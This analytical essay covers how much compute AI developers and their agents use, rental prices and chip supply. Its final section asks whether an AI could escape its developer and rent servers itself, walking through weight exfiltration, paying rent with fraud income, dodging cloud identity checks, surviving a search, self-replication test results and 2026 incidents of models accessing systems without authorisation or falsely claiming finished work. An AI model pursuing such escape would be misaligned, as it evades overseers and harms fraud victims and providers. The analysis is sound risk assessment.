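A developer may control millions of H100e while its AI agents work with a small fraction of them. The agents run on some chips and may also be allowed to start experiments on others, in which case they direct much more computation than they consume. In Dean's late-2027 forecast, agents run on 6% of the developer's chips, and the experiments take up 35%. Employees would still decide how to use the chips that serve customers or carry out the main training runs, unless they handed those decisions to the agents too.

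A developer does not fully control some of the compute it uses. In 2025, about 10% of Anthropic's compute ran Claude for customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to Epoch AI, a developer may be unable to move such chips to research even when it pays for them.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents ran at once on its main internal platform. The earlier estimate from Li and Bye's figures was that a GB300 can run one to five agents using a frontier model. If so, these agents needed 15,000 to 76,000 H100e. Anthropic had at least 1.67 million H100e by the middle of 2026, counting its fleet at the end of 2025, Colossus 1 and the chips Amazon had added at its Indiana site. The agents on this platform therefore used about 1% to 5% of Anthropic's compute. Dean had forecast that research agents would use 4% in 2026.

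The true share could be lower if many of the agents were waiting for tests to finish, or higher if Anthropic ran many more on other platforms. The 30,000 agents would do as much work as 1,100 to 11,000 people if each wrote 10 tokens a second and needed as many tokens as GPT-5 does for software work.

### The reference developer's share

The training cluster's 1.45 million H100e would be about 4% of the AI compute running at the end of 2026, which sets a lower limit on the developer's share. The developer also needs chips for the rest of its research. If the final run uses a tenth of the research programme's compute, the whole programme takes about 35 billion H100e-hours. Finishing it in one year would take 4 million H100e running continuously, and finishing it in two would take 2 million. If the developer used an equal number of chips to serve customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, its fleet would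 be 4 million to 8 million H100e.

A fleet of 6 million chips is in the middle of this range. OpenAI would have 5 million to 7 million at the end of 2026 if it tripled or quadrupled its compute during the year. A fleet of 6 million would be 14% to 18% of running chips, depending on how long installation takes, or 11% of all chips sold.

| Use in the reference case | Share | H100e, average over a year |
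|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 50% | 3 million |
| Final training run | 7% | 0.4 million |
| Experiments, training data and other research | 39% | 2.3 million |
| Internal agents | 4% | 0.24 million |

The final run's share is an average over the whole year. During the 100 days it lasts, the run would use nearly half of the chips set aside for research, so experiments would have to slow down. The agents' 240,000 H100e could run about 600,000 copies of the reference model at 10% utilisation.

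According to Epoch AI, H100e figures are most accurate for training, so a developer with mostly new chips would have a larger share of the world's capacity to run agents than of its H100e.

### Moving chips away from customers

We can estimate what the developer would lose by comparing what customers pay with the cost of the chips that serve them. OpenAI had revenue of $13 billion in 2025 and spent about $8 billion on compute for customers, so each dollar of that compute brought in about $1.60. Anthropic planned to spend about $6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, or $24 billion at an annual rate, and its annualised revenue was approaching $45 billion by May, according to Epoch AI. If a third of the compute served customers, each dollar of that third brought in about $5.60. That is probably near the top of the range, because Anthropic's revenue was growing unusually fast at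 the time.

At the reference price of $2 per H100e-hour, a million H100e cost $17.5 billion a year. By moving that many from customers to internal work, the developer would therefore lose between $28 billion and $98 billion a year in revenue, or $7 billion to $25 billion over three months. It would lose less than the average revenue per chip at first, because it could start by limiting free use. Later cuts would affect paying customers, some of whom might leave for good.

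In return, the developer would get about 2.5 million more copies at 10% utilisation, equal to 90,000 to 900,000 humans working around the clock if the copies needed as many tokens as GPT-5. The lost revenue would be $31,000 to $1.1 million a year for each of these workers, or $7,000 to $260,000 for the hours of one full-time employee. At the low end, almost any useful research would justify the move, but at the high end each full-time employee's worth of research would have to be as valuable as a well-paid engineer's work. If Dean is right that experiments would be the bottleneck, the developer would gain more by giving most of the chips to experiments than by running more agents.

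A fast-growing developer could avoid cutting service. If the reference fleet quadrupled in a year and customers kept the same 3 million H100e, their share would fall from 50% to 12.5%, almost exactly Dean's figure for late 2027. The developer would keep its existing sales but give up new ones, which could be hard to sustain because both OpenAI and Anthropic depend on growing revenue or outside investment to pay for new chips.

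Google and Meta have another source of chips. On Epoch AI's median assumptions, Google was using about 700,000 H100e at the end of 2025 for internal work unrelated to DeepMind, such as choosing advertisements. It could have given them to DeepMind without taking any from cloud customers. Meta had about 800,000 outside its AI lab. Both companies credit AI with recent growth in their advertising businesses, so reassigning these chips would also reduce their revenue.

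## Estimating how fast the developer could add servers

With enough money, the developer of the first human-level system could probably rent several hundred thousand more H100e within weeks. Over the next year, most of its growth would come from capacity it had already ordered, because other buyers have claimed most of the rest. By the third year it might buy half of the world's new chips, but to pay for them it would have to sell as much AI work as tens of millions of people could do.

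### Whether it could outbid everyone

Steven Byrnes thinks the number of copies a developer could run on its own chips matters only briefly. A company whose system can do any remote job can pay more for rented cloud chips than any other customer, because it can turn them directly into professional work. It can then spend the profit on more chips, until most of the world's AI compute runs its system. If two companies have such systems, they will bid against each other, but the chips will run human-level AI whichever wins.

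The forecasters Byrnes was answering counted only the chips used for training. They expected rivals to compete for other chips, and they thought a government in charge of the project might keep the AI off outside servers. They also listed events that could hold AI at about human level for years, such as a regulatory pause or a war over Taiwan. Byrnes replied that most of these events would delay the next model without stopping the spread of an existing one. A war that halted chip production, for example, would leave existing chips running.

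Another participant agreed that the developer could eventually outbid everyone but thought the first round of buying would be modest. The developer first has to earn the money by selling the AI's work, and cloud companies have to wait for existing contracts to end. Even so, a small fraction of the world's chips could greatly increase the number of copies. Byrnes accepted that there might be a delay but doubted that much would happen during it to change what came afterwards.

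Byrnes seems right that rivals will sell compute, as SpaceX did when it rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in an August 2026 interview that compute normally costs $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt, but Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. Anthropic could therefore offer SpaceX $25 million or more. Patel is less sure that Google, Meta or Amazon would sell most of their capacity at any likely price.

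Customer demand has not been especially slow to grow either. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Tom's Hardware reports that the company says demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. But a developer also has to be able to sell its system. Dylan Patel points out that OpenAI and Anthropic held back their best models in 2026 for safety reasons, which limits how much they can earn from each megawatt and how much they can offer for more capacity.

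Existing contracts are a bigger obstacle. A small cloud company usually needs a customer's commitment before lenders will finance a new site, so customers reserve most compute well before it is built. But some contracts are easy to end. Either side can cancel the $1.25 billion-a-month agreement between SpaceX and Anthropic on 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A developer with a human-level system could get those chips in about three months by offering SpaceX more money.

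Security rules limit which servers the developer can use. Anthropic already runs its models on chips owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But Dwarkesh Patel says in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* that the leading developers can't rely on spot machines, which anyone can rent by the hour at short notice, because they need large clusters and have to protect their weights and their customers' data. A government project could have stricter rules, although Byrnes expects those rules to contain the system for only a few months.

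Part of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Byrnes asks how much of the world's compute would run human-level AI from any company. One developer's share also depends heavily on its rivals. Two equally good bidders would split the chips and drive up the rent, leaving much of the profit with the cloud companies.

### Why rents could rise tenfold

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host who is not related to Dylan Patel, argues that better AI will make compute much more expensive. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year, while the leading developers' compute has grown only threefold. If both trends continued, Anthropic's revenue would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To earn that much from so few chips, it would have to raise its profit margins, use a larger share of its compute to serve customers, or pay more for compute and pass the cost on. He expects compute prices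 to rise because developers want to keep chips for research, and margins alone would have to reach the mid-90s in percentage terms, which he finds hard to believe.

He reasons that if one H100e could run a human-level software engineer, the chip should rent for over $250,000 a year at current salaries, about 15 times the spot price when he wrote. Adding ten million such engineers might make each one worth less, but he compares them to skilled immigrants, and economists generally think skilled immigration does not lower wages in the long run.

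Expensive chips would help whoever had the best model. At $20 per H100e-hour, a weak model that needed more tokens for the same job would cost much more to run, so customers would pay a large premium for an efficient one. Newcomers without revenue would struggle to rent chips. Dwarkesh Patel also expects low-value uses, such as generating short videos, to disappear.

Rents have already risen. Between January and late October 2026, they rose 160% for Nvidia's H200 and 35% for the older H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Nvidia said in November that customers renewing multi-year contracts for Hopper chips were paying up to twice the original price, as ITHome reports in *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*. Large blocks of chips cost even more. Google's $920 million a month for 110,000 SpaceX chips is about $4.60 per H100e-hour, if each chip counts as 2.5 H100e.

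### Value and price

Critics of the essay objected that it treats the value of a chip's output as the price of the chip. If several companies can supply AI engineers, they will undercut each other, and much of the gain will go to their customers. The comparison with immigration is also weak, because immigrants spend their wages and arrive gradually, while a company can copy an AI worker as fast as it can find chips. A commenter on Dwarkesh Patel's essay suggested that the $250,000 might later fall to $50,000.

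Bitcoin mining shows that machines can produce something valuable without staying expensive permanently. The network pays out a fixed number of new coins, so as miners add machines, each machine's earnings fall towards the cost of buying and powering it. AI has no such fixed payout. If chips stay scarce, their owners and manufacturers can keep charging high prices until supply catches up. The objection is therefore strongest in the long run, when factories have had time to expand.

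Even if rents rise, today's AI services need not get more expensive, because each new generation of models does the same work with less compute. According to Nvidia, the price of tokens fell nearly 60% between May and November 2026, while rents rose.

If an engineer's work is worth $250,000 a year, the value of the work one H100e can do depends heavily on the model's efficiency. In the reference case, at 10% utilisation, the chip produces about 25 tokens a second. If the model used as many tokens as GPT-5 does for software work and ran all week, the chip would do the work of 0.4 to 3.8 full-time engineers, worth $11 to $110 per H100e-hour. But if an hour of human work took 14 million tokens, the chip would produce only about 77 cents' worth of engineering an hour, too little for the developer to outbid other buyers.

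A tenfold rise would therefore require an efficient system, little competition and salaries that stayed high as AI workers multiplied. Dylan Patel expects a smaller increase in the near term. He thinks most compute will still sell for less than $20 million per megawatt per year at the end of 2027, or about $1.60 per H100e-hour on GB200s. Sellers that build before finding a customer, as SpaceX and Meta do, could charge $25 million to $50 million, or about $2 to $4 per H100e-hour.

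### How fast the supply can grow

Higher rents encourage companies to make more chips, but increasing production takes years. Growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips has slowed from roughly 6x a year in 2023 to 2.5x a year now, according to Epoch AI. Dylan Patel estimates that the world is adding 30 gigawatts of AI compute in 2026 and will add about 50 in 2027, 70 in 2028 and 90 to 100 in 2029. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so computing power will grow faster than the number of gigawatts.

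Dwarkesh Patel breaks the threefold annual growth in compute capacity into three factors: 1.4x from better chips, 1.2x from new factories, and 1.8x from manufacturers shifting production from phones and other devices to AI. On N3, an advanced process run by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, AI's share of wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) should rise from 60% to 86% by the end of 2027. Little production will then be left to shift, and without that factor capacity would grow only about 1.7x a year.

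Memory can run short before processors do. According to Epoch AI, AI chip production in 2025 was limited by high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors. Dylan Patel said earlier in 2026 that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips takes about 170,000 memory wafers and 55,000 wafers made with TSMC's N3 process. He says memory companies have been raising their prices very quickly, while TSMC has been slow to raise its own.

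New chip factories also need the Dutch company ASML's machines, which print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. In the interview, Dwarkesh Patel estimated that $6 billion of factory investment could add a gigawatt of chips a year, and that each gigawatt earns AI companies about $100 billion a year. Dylan Patel agreed that such profits would eventually bring more investment. But ASML depends on mirrors from Carl Zeiss, and Dylan Patel expects the supply chain to support only about 100 machines in 2030. He doesn't expect an emergency expansion in the next three years, partly because the money is already needed elsewhere.

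Data centres need land, buildings and power as well as chips. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that permits, lawsuits and supply problems could delay power connections, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. In June 2026 US federal regulators ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, as IBTimes UK reports in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Dylan Patel says restrictions on data centres in several US states would reduce supply and raise costs.

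A developer with a site and chips ready can expand quickly. Colossus 1 grew from 100,000 to 200,000 H100e between September 2024 and February 2025, according to Epoch AI. Starting a new site usually takes longer. In July 2026, the data-centre company TeraWulf disclosed a lease for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, with delivery spread across 2027 and 2028. Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

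Much of the near-term supply already has a buyer. Dylan Patel calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed for as much as 40% to 50% of the compute due in 2027. Ko's *AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다* reports that the cloud company Nebius expects buyers to take all the capacity opening that year and thinks 2028 could be similar. Nvidia says the big cloud companies and their newer competitors are already using all the compute it has supplied.

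### What developers have already ordered

Anthropic has disclosed the most about its plans. In November 2026 it raised its reported obligations slightly, to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. About $70 billion of this is due in the first 12 months, and the rest averages $117 billion a year, enough to pay for roughly 8 to 12 gigawatts at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt.

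| Supplier | Anthropic's agreement | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to 5 gigawatts, over $100 billion | Over ten years |
| Google and Broadcom | About 3.5 gigawatts | 2027–2031 |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Through 2029 |
| Anthropic Direct partners | $125.2 billion in lease payments | Five-year lease |

The first two rows come from InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* and the others from UA.News. Anthropic Direct is the company's plan to lease computing capacity in data centres run by outside partners, so that it relies less on cloud companies that compete with it. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, while it spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year.

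Anthropic would owe much of this money even if customers stopped buying. Reuters reported in September that about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK. Customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Dario Amodei therefore plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what he thinks possible. If Anthropic built a human-level system that sold well, it would probably have ordered too little compute.

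Less is public about OpenAI's orders, but Dylan Patel expects both companies to have more than 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Existing fixed-price orders would be worth more if rents rose, because the developer would keep paying the old rate while new customers paid more.

### What $10 billion would rent

At $2 an hour, renting one H100e costs $17,520 a year. A developer with $10 billion could rent about 570,000 for a year. At 10% utilisation, those would run about 1.4 million copies of the reference system, each producing 10 tokens a second. If rents rose fivefold, the same money would rent about 114,000 H100e, enough to run about 285,000 copies.

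The table also gives the yearly compute cost of a full-time worker, assuming the copies run all week and use as many tokens as GPT-5 does for software work.

| Rent per H100e-hour | H100e for a year | Copies | Cost per full-time worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 (reference case) | 570,000 | 1.4 million | $4,600–46,000 |
| $2.74 (H100 deals, October 2026) | 420,000 | 1.0 million | $6,400–64,000 |
| $4.60 (Google's SpaceX deal) | 250,000 | 620,000 | $11,000–107,000 |
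| $10 (fivefold rise) | 114,000 | 285,000 | $23,000–232,000 |
| $20 (tenfold rise) | 57,000 | 143,000 | $46,000–464,000 |

The October price comes from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At $10 an hour, the low end of the range is still cheaper than almost any professional, but the high end costs nearly as much as Dwarkesh Patel's software engineer. A developer with an inefficient system would stop bidding before rents rose tenfold, unless it needed the copies for its own research.

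The main obstacle to an order of this size is finding enough chips in suitable data centres, because other customers have already booked them. Chip production is a smaller obstacle. If chip sales in the third quarter of 2026 were about 9 million H100e, as the trend suggests, 570,000 was less than a week's output.

### Weeks, a year and three years

Within weeks, the developer could reassign its own chips from serving customers and rent whatever large blocks were available. Anthropic added about 280,000 H100e in a single deal, for Colossus 1. Its $5 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026 would have been about 500,000 to 830,000 H100e, if it used all the capacity within the quarter and paid between $2.74 and $4.60 an hour. A developer with a human-level system might add a similar amount, enough to run 700,000 to 2 million more copies of the reference system.

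How many servers the developer could add within a year depends mostly on what it has already ordered. If the reference developer's 6 million H100e tripled or quadrupled, as OpenAI's fleet has been doing, it would gain 12 million to 18 million. It could also try to outbid other customers for more. If sales keep growing 2.5x a year, winning a further 5% to 10% of the chips sold in 2027 would add about 4 million to 8 million H100e, enough to run 10 million to 20 million copies of the AI. The developer would have to start bidding early in the year, because the chips also need sites with power.

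Three years is long enough for Byrnes's argument to apply to most of the market. By Dylan Patel's figures, the world will add about 215 gigawatts of AI compute from 2027 to 2029, roughly 70% of the total running at the end of that period. Today's contracts cover only part of that new capacity. If the developer won half of it, it would have at least 150 million H100e, enough to run about 375 million copies. At an annual rent of $25 million to $50 million per megawatt, it would pay $2.7 trillion to $5.4 trillion a year.

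To pay that rent, the developer would have to sell a lot of work. Even at the high end of GPT-5's token use, the chips would do the work of 57 million full-time employees, more than 40% of the US full-time workforce in 2024. Salaries for that work would probably fall before the developer could sell that much, which would reduce what it could pay for chips. Epoch AI thinks that once the leading developers have no more chips to take over from other customers, they can keep quadrupling their compute only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. In its simple illustration, two developers that together start with 20% of the world's compute, and grow a third faster than the total, take about two and a half years to reach 40% and nearly five to reach 80%.

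## Judging whether the AI could obtain servers on its own

A developer can get more servers by signing contracts and borrowing money. An AI acting without its developer could do neither in its own name, but it could sell the same professional work. Renting servers for the smallest possible operation of the reference system would cost about $1.3 million a year, which a few dozen professionals could earn. Growing large and staying in operation would be much harder. No incident made public by November 2026 shows an AI keeping servers of its own.

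### What would have to hold

For an AI to run on servers that it controlled, four conditions would have to hold together:

- its weights are available somewhere other than the developer's machines
- it can get enough chips, linked closely enough to run the model
- its income covers the rent
- the operation lasts, although the developer, the owners of the chips and the authorities all have reasons to end it

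An agent can act on outside computers while its weights stay on the developer's chips, but the developer can then stop it by switching off those chips. An AI becomes independent only when a copy of its weights runs elsewhere. Preventing the weights from leaving depends mainly on the developer's own security. A US rule of January 2025 would have added export controls on some model weights, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The department formally withdrew most of the rule in November 2026, including the export category for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

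The reference model needs at least nine H100 servers, as calculated earlier, and they have to be close together. Scattered computers would be a poor substitute even if they had enough memory in total, because each token passes through every layer of the model, and the layers take up the memory of all nine servers. If the servers were in nine different places and each transfer between them took 50 milliseconds, a token would take about half a second. Each of the 30 copies would then write two tokens a second instead of 13, and there would be no memory left for extra copies to make up the loss. The rent per million tokens would rise from about $105 to about $700.

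### Rent against income

At $2 per chip-hour, a month's rent for nine servers is about $105,000, which the AI might have to pay before it had sold any work. After that, whether it could pay depends on how many tokens it uses to do what takes a human an hour. The table uses the range for GPT-5 on software tasks, from 100,000 to a million tokens.

| Operation | Rent per year | Human work it could do per year | Income needed per hour of that work |
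|---|---|---|---|
| Nine H100 servers | $1.3 million | 12,000–123,000 hours | $10–103 |
| Eighteen H100 servers | $2.5 million | 107,000–1.1 million hours | $2.40–24 |
| 10,000 H100e | $175 million | 7.9–79 million hours | $2.20–22 |

A programmer earns $50 to $100 an hour. At the inefficient end of the range, an AI on nine servers would have to charge at least as much as a well-paid programmer just to cover its rent. With eighteen servers it could charge a quarter of that, because the extra memory holds many more copies of the model. The smallest cluster that can run the model is therefore a poor choice for an AI that has to earn its rent, and the practical minimum rent is closer to $2.5 million a year.

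If an hour of human work took 14 million tokens, even the largest operation in the table would need to charge more than $300 for each hour of work it sold. A first system that inefficient could support itself only by doing work that few people can do. Whether the AI could support itself and whether it could replace office workers thus both depend on how many tokens an hour of human work takes, which is uncertain.

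The developer would also be selling the same model. If it owned its chips, it would pay about 70 cents per H100e-hour, while the AI would pay $2 or more. In any lawful market where the developer chose to compete on price, it could undercut the AI and still make a profit. The AI would have to rely on work that the developer refused to sell, on customers who had reason to avoid the developer, or on crime.

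### METR's threat model

METR examined the whole question in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), which considered AI agents that had left human control and paid for their own computing. As an example of possible income, METR calculated that agents with 5% of the market for one common type of email fraud would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It found no decisive barrier to such agents multiplying on a large scale.

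METR's marker for a large operation was 10,000 H100e. At $2 an hour, that costs:

10,000 × $2 × 8,760 hours ≈ $175 million a year

Renting 10,000 H100e for a year at the October 2026 H100 price of $2.74 per hour would cost $240 million. The income METR estimates would therefore cover an operation of this size, but possibly not much growth beyond it. On 10,000 H100e, the reference system could do the work of about 900 to 9,000 people around the clock, if it used as many tokens as GPT-5.

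The income estimate is the weakest part of this comparison. It assumes the AI would take a share of an existing criminal market, but banks and companies would change their defences if losses rose, and human criminals with access to similar models would compete for the same money. The estimate shows that at least one market contains enough money, but nobody has measured how much of it an AI could collect.

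Even if no single barrier is decisive, several partial ones could together stop an operation. If it had to overcome five obstacles and had an independent 70% chance with each, it would overcome all five only 17% of the time. The real chances are not independent, since an AI able to overcome one obstacle is more likely to overcome the others. It could also try again wherever a failure did no lasting harm. Researchers at METR disagreed about whether weak agents would ever reach 10,000 H100e. The reference system is a strong agent by assumption, so their disagreement matters more for weaker systems.

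### Smuggling as a yardstick

The computing power of 10,000 H100e is small compared with the chip market. It is about 0.03% of the AI computing power likely to be running at the end of 2026. Based on Epoch AI's figure for its deliveries, Broadcom shipped that much computing power in TPUs every 11 hours in the third quarter of 2026.

People have also obtained far more than this illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, in violation of US export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 is 66 times METR's marker and about 3% of the world's stock at the time.

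Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. For the first estimate, it added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100e. It then adjusted for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each probably sold, which gave 700,000. The greatest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's median assumption is that authorities and reporters have found about a quarter of the diverted chips, but it allows for a range of 10% to 80%.

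Other evidence supports this. An analyst at the publication ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000 H100e through 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Chips are therefore smuggled past export controls on a far larger scale than METR had in mind. One alleged scheme, involving employees of the server maker Supermicro, accounts for about 141,000 H100e. But the smugglers were people with companies, premises and contacts, and they sold to buyers in a country where trading in these chips is legal. The organisers of the alleged Supermicro scheme would also have handled far more money than METR expected AI agents to earn in a year, since prosecutors value the servers at $2.5 billion.

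A smuggler's job also ends once a chip reaches its buyer, and a later investigation may not recover the chip. But an AI that rents servers has to keep paying for them every month, and the provider can switch them off at any time. So although the smuggling figures are good evidence that governments lose track of chips, they are weak evidence that an AI could hold on to them.

### Identity checks on cloud customers

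US law requires some checks on who uses rented chips, mainly to keep Chinese companies from using them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says it issued the current rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, to stop companies from getting around chip export controls by renting chips in third countries. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service its export rules didn't cover, because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

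The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the site will provide a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. It also covers companies whose parent company is headquartered in one of those places. "Large" means a total processing performance (TPP) above 12 million. TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. Linked data centres count as one site.

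The supplier must keep records of the foreign data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't give enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before going ahead, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also applies to chips already installed if a data centre later rents them to the restricted companies. A separate January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows some chip exports to China only if the buyer checks the identity of remote users.

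These rules would hinder an AI only indirectly. They concern a customer's nationality and owners, and create no general duty to identify everyone who rents a chip. Nine H100 servers have a TPP of about 1.2 million, a tenth of the threshold. METR's 10,000 H100e would be 13 times the threshold, but a licence would be required only if the customer had ties to one of the listed places. Because an AI has no headquarters, the licence requirement would depend on the person or company that signed on its behalf.

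The rule may also change. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. WilmerHale points out that BIS had earlier supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation to do so.

Cloud companies have a commercial reason to check that customers can pay, whatever the law requires. These checks are stricter for large contracts, so they would probably be a greater obstacle to an AI renting 10,000 H100e than to one renting 72.

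### Growing and surviving

Starting with nine servers, an operation would have to grow about 140-fold to reach METR's marker. If it spent all its income on rent, its growth would depend on two ratios:

chips next month = chips this month × (income ÷ rent) × share of chips it keeps

The last term accounts for chips that a provider, the developer or the authorities take away. If income is twice the rent and nobody intervenes, the operation doubles every month and reaches 10,000 H100e in about seven months. If it also loses a quarter of its chips each month, reaching that size takes about a year. But if income is only 1.2 times the rent, an operation with the same losses shrinks by 10% a month.

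This arithmetic explains why people can look at the same obstacles and reach opposite conclusions. A very profitable operation can survive heavy losses, but even modest losses would end one that barely covers its rent. The formula also assumes that there are enough customers and chips to rent. Both become harder to find as the operation grows, especially chips, because other buyers have already reserved most of the capacity due to open in 2027.

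The response would probably grow with the operation. A few servers might go unnoticed among millions, but an operation that took hundreds of millions of dollars a year through fraud would attract the attention of banks, police and intelligence agencies. The developer would also have reason to act, because it would face legal claims and could lose customers. It would know better than anyone how the model behaves, and it could use its own copies to search for the missing ones. Rival developers and cloud companies might help, since none of them would want to host the AI.

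On the other hand, a response takes time to organise, and the AI would work around the clock. Providers in different countries answer to different authorities. If the developer didn't know its weights had been copied, it would not start looking. Nobody has good data on how quickly such a search would succeed, so any estimate of the share of chips the AI would lose each month is little more than a guess.

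### Tests of self-replication

Researchers have tested some of the skills involved. The most detailed work is *RepliBench*, a set of 20 evaluations from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It covers four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, starting a copy on new machines, and keeping access to those machines. The tests take place in closed environments, with simulated cloud companies and payment services where possible.

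AISI first tested seven leading models. The best of them had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations. It met the same standard on the hardest versions of nine. A model can meet this standard by succeeding on only 7% of its attempts, and a real bank or cloud company might not allow ten. All the models failed the identity check, but AISI expected later models to find it easier as image generation improved.

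AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracked results on 11 of the evaluations and found rapid progress. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at starting copies of themselves and keeping access to machines.

AISI nevertheless thought that models were unlikely to succeed in the real world. The tests are simplified, and they measure each skill separately, while a real AI would have to complete the steps in order without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of completing each of four stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI designed the tests mainly to rule out the danger, reasoning that a model that fails some of the necessary tasks probably can't replicate by itself. The tests become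 less useful for this as scores rise, and even passing all of them would not prove that a model could complete the whole process.

The scores may also understate what a willing model could do. AISI saw models refuse tasks after noticing that they were in a simulation, skip steps that seemed unethical, and claim to have finished work they had not started.

Later results suggest that starting copies is no longer such a weak point. In tests published in May 2026, models had to start a working copy of a model on another computer that had known security flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts. GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.6-27B, which is small enough to run on a gaming card, each succeeded in 33%. An older, larger Qwen model succeeded in 6% to 19%. In an earlier experiment, 11 of 32 AI systems, including some with only 14 billion parameters, started separate copies of themselves when researchers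 asked them to.

None of these models had to earn money, pay rent or resist a determined search. The researchers also told the models to replicate, and as of December 2025, AISI had no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously. The results are therefore better evidence that a model can start a copy of itself than that it can earn income and survive, which are decisive in the growth formula.

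### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have acknowledged that their models accessed real computer systems without authorisation during research or testing, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026). None of the published accounts describes an AI going on to keep servers of its own. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) says that AIs have broken into systems and out of test environments, but he calls full escape hypothetical, though perhaps near.

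METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, concluded that agents inside the leading companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations but could not have made them highly robust. In its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, METR said it knew of no agents that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. When agents misbehaved, they were usually trying to finish a difficult task or appear to have finished it. An AI with that motive might do serious damage but would have little reason to build a business and rent servers for years.

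IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that in September Dario Amodei warned that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of computers that someone controls without their owners' permission. His warning is mainly about damage to the internet. An AI that ran itself on a botnet would pay no rent, so the comparison of income and rent would not apply. But most computers have no high-end AI chip, and those that do are rarely linked closely enough for the reference model, so a botnet would suit a much smaller model.

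### Open weights and smaller models

If the developer published the weights, or an open-weight model caught up some months later, the first condition would then hold. People could deliberately run the AI and give it what it lacks, such as a legal identity, a bank account and a place to keep the servers. Some might let it act without supervision. The AI would not need to obtain servers entirely on its own, and checks on customers would stop it only if they also stopped the people helping it.

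Smaller models would weaken the other barriers. A version that fit on one eight-chip H100 server would cost about $140,000 a year to run, and one that fit on a single H100 would cost about $17,500, or $48 a day. An hour of programming work a day could cover that. The single-chip version would not need a cluster, and its order would look like thousands of others. A version that ran on a gaming card would not need a cloud company. The earlier estimates suggest that models could shrink this far within about two to five years of the first system.

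Large operations would also become cheaper. A model with 50 billion active parameters needs a fortieth of the reference model's computation per token. If it used the same number of tokens for each job, 250 H100e could do the work of 10,000 running the reference model, for about $4.4 million a year instead of $175 million. Any government limit set in chips or dollars would have to fall at the same rate to keep its effect.

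However, everyone else would benefit from the smaller model too. If anyone could run a human-level programmer for $2 an hour, customers would not keep paying $50, and an AI working for itself would lose most of its profit. The people defending computers and bank accounts would also have many more copies to help them. An operation with 10,000 H100e would still be competing with a developer that had 600 times as many.
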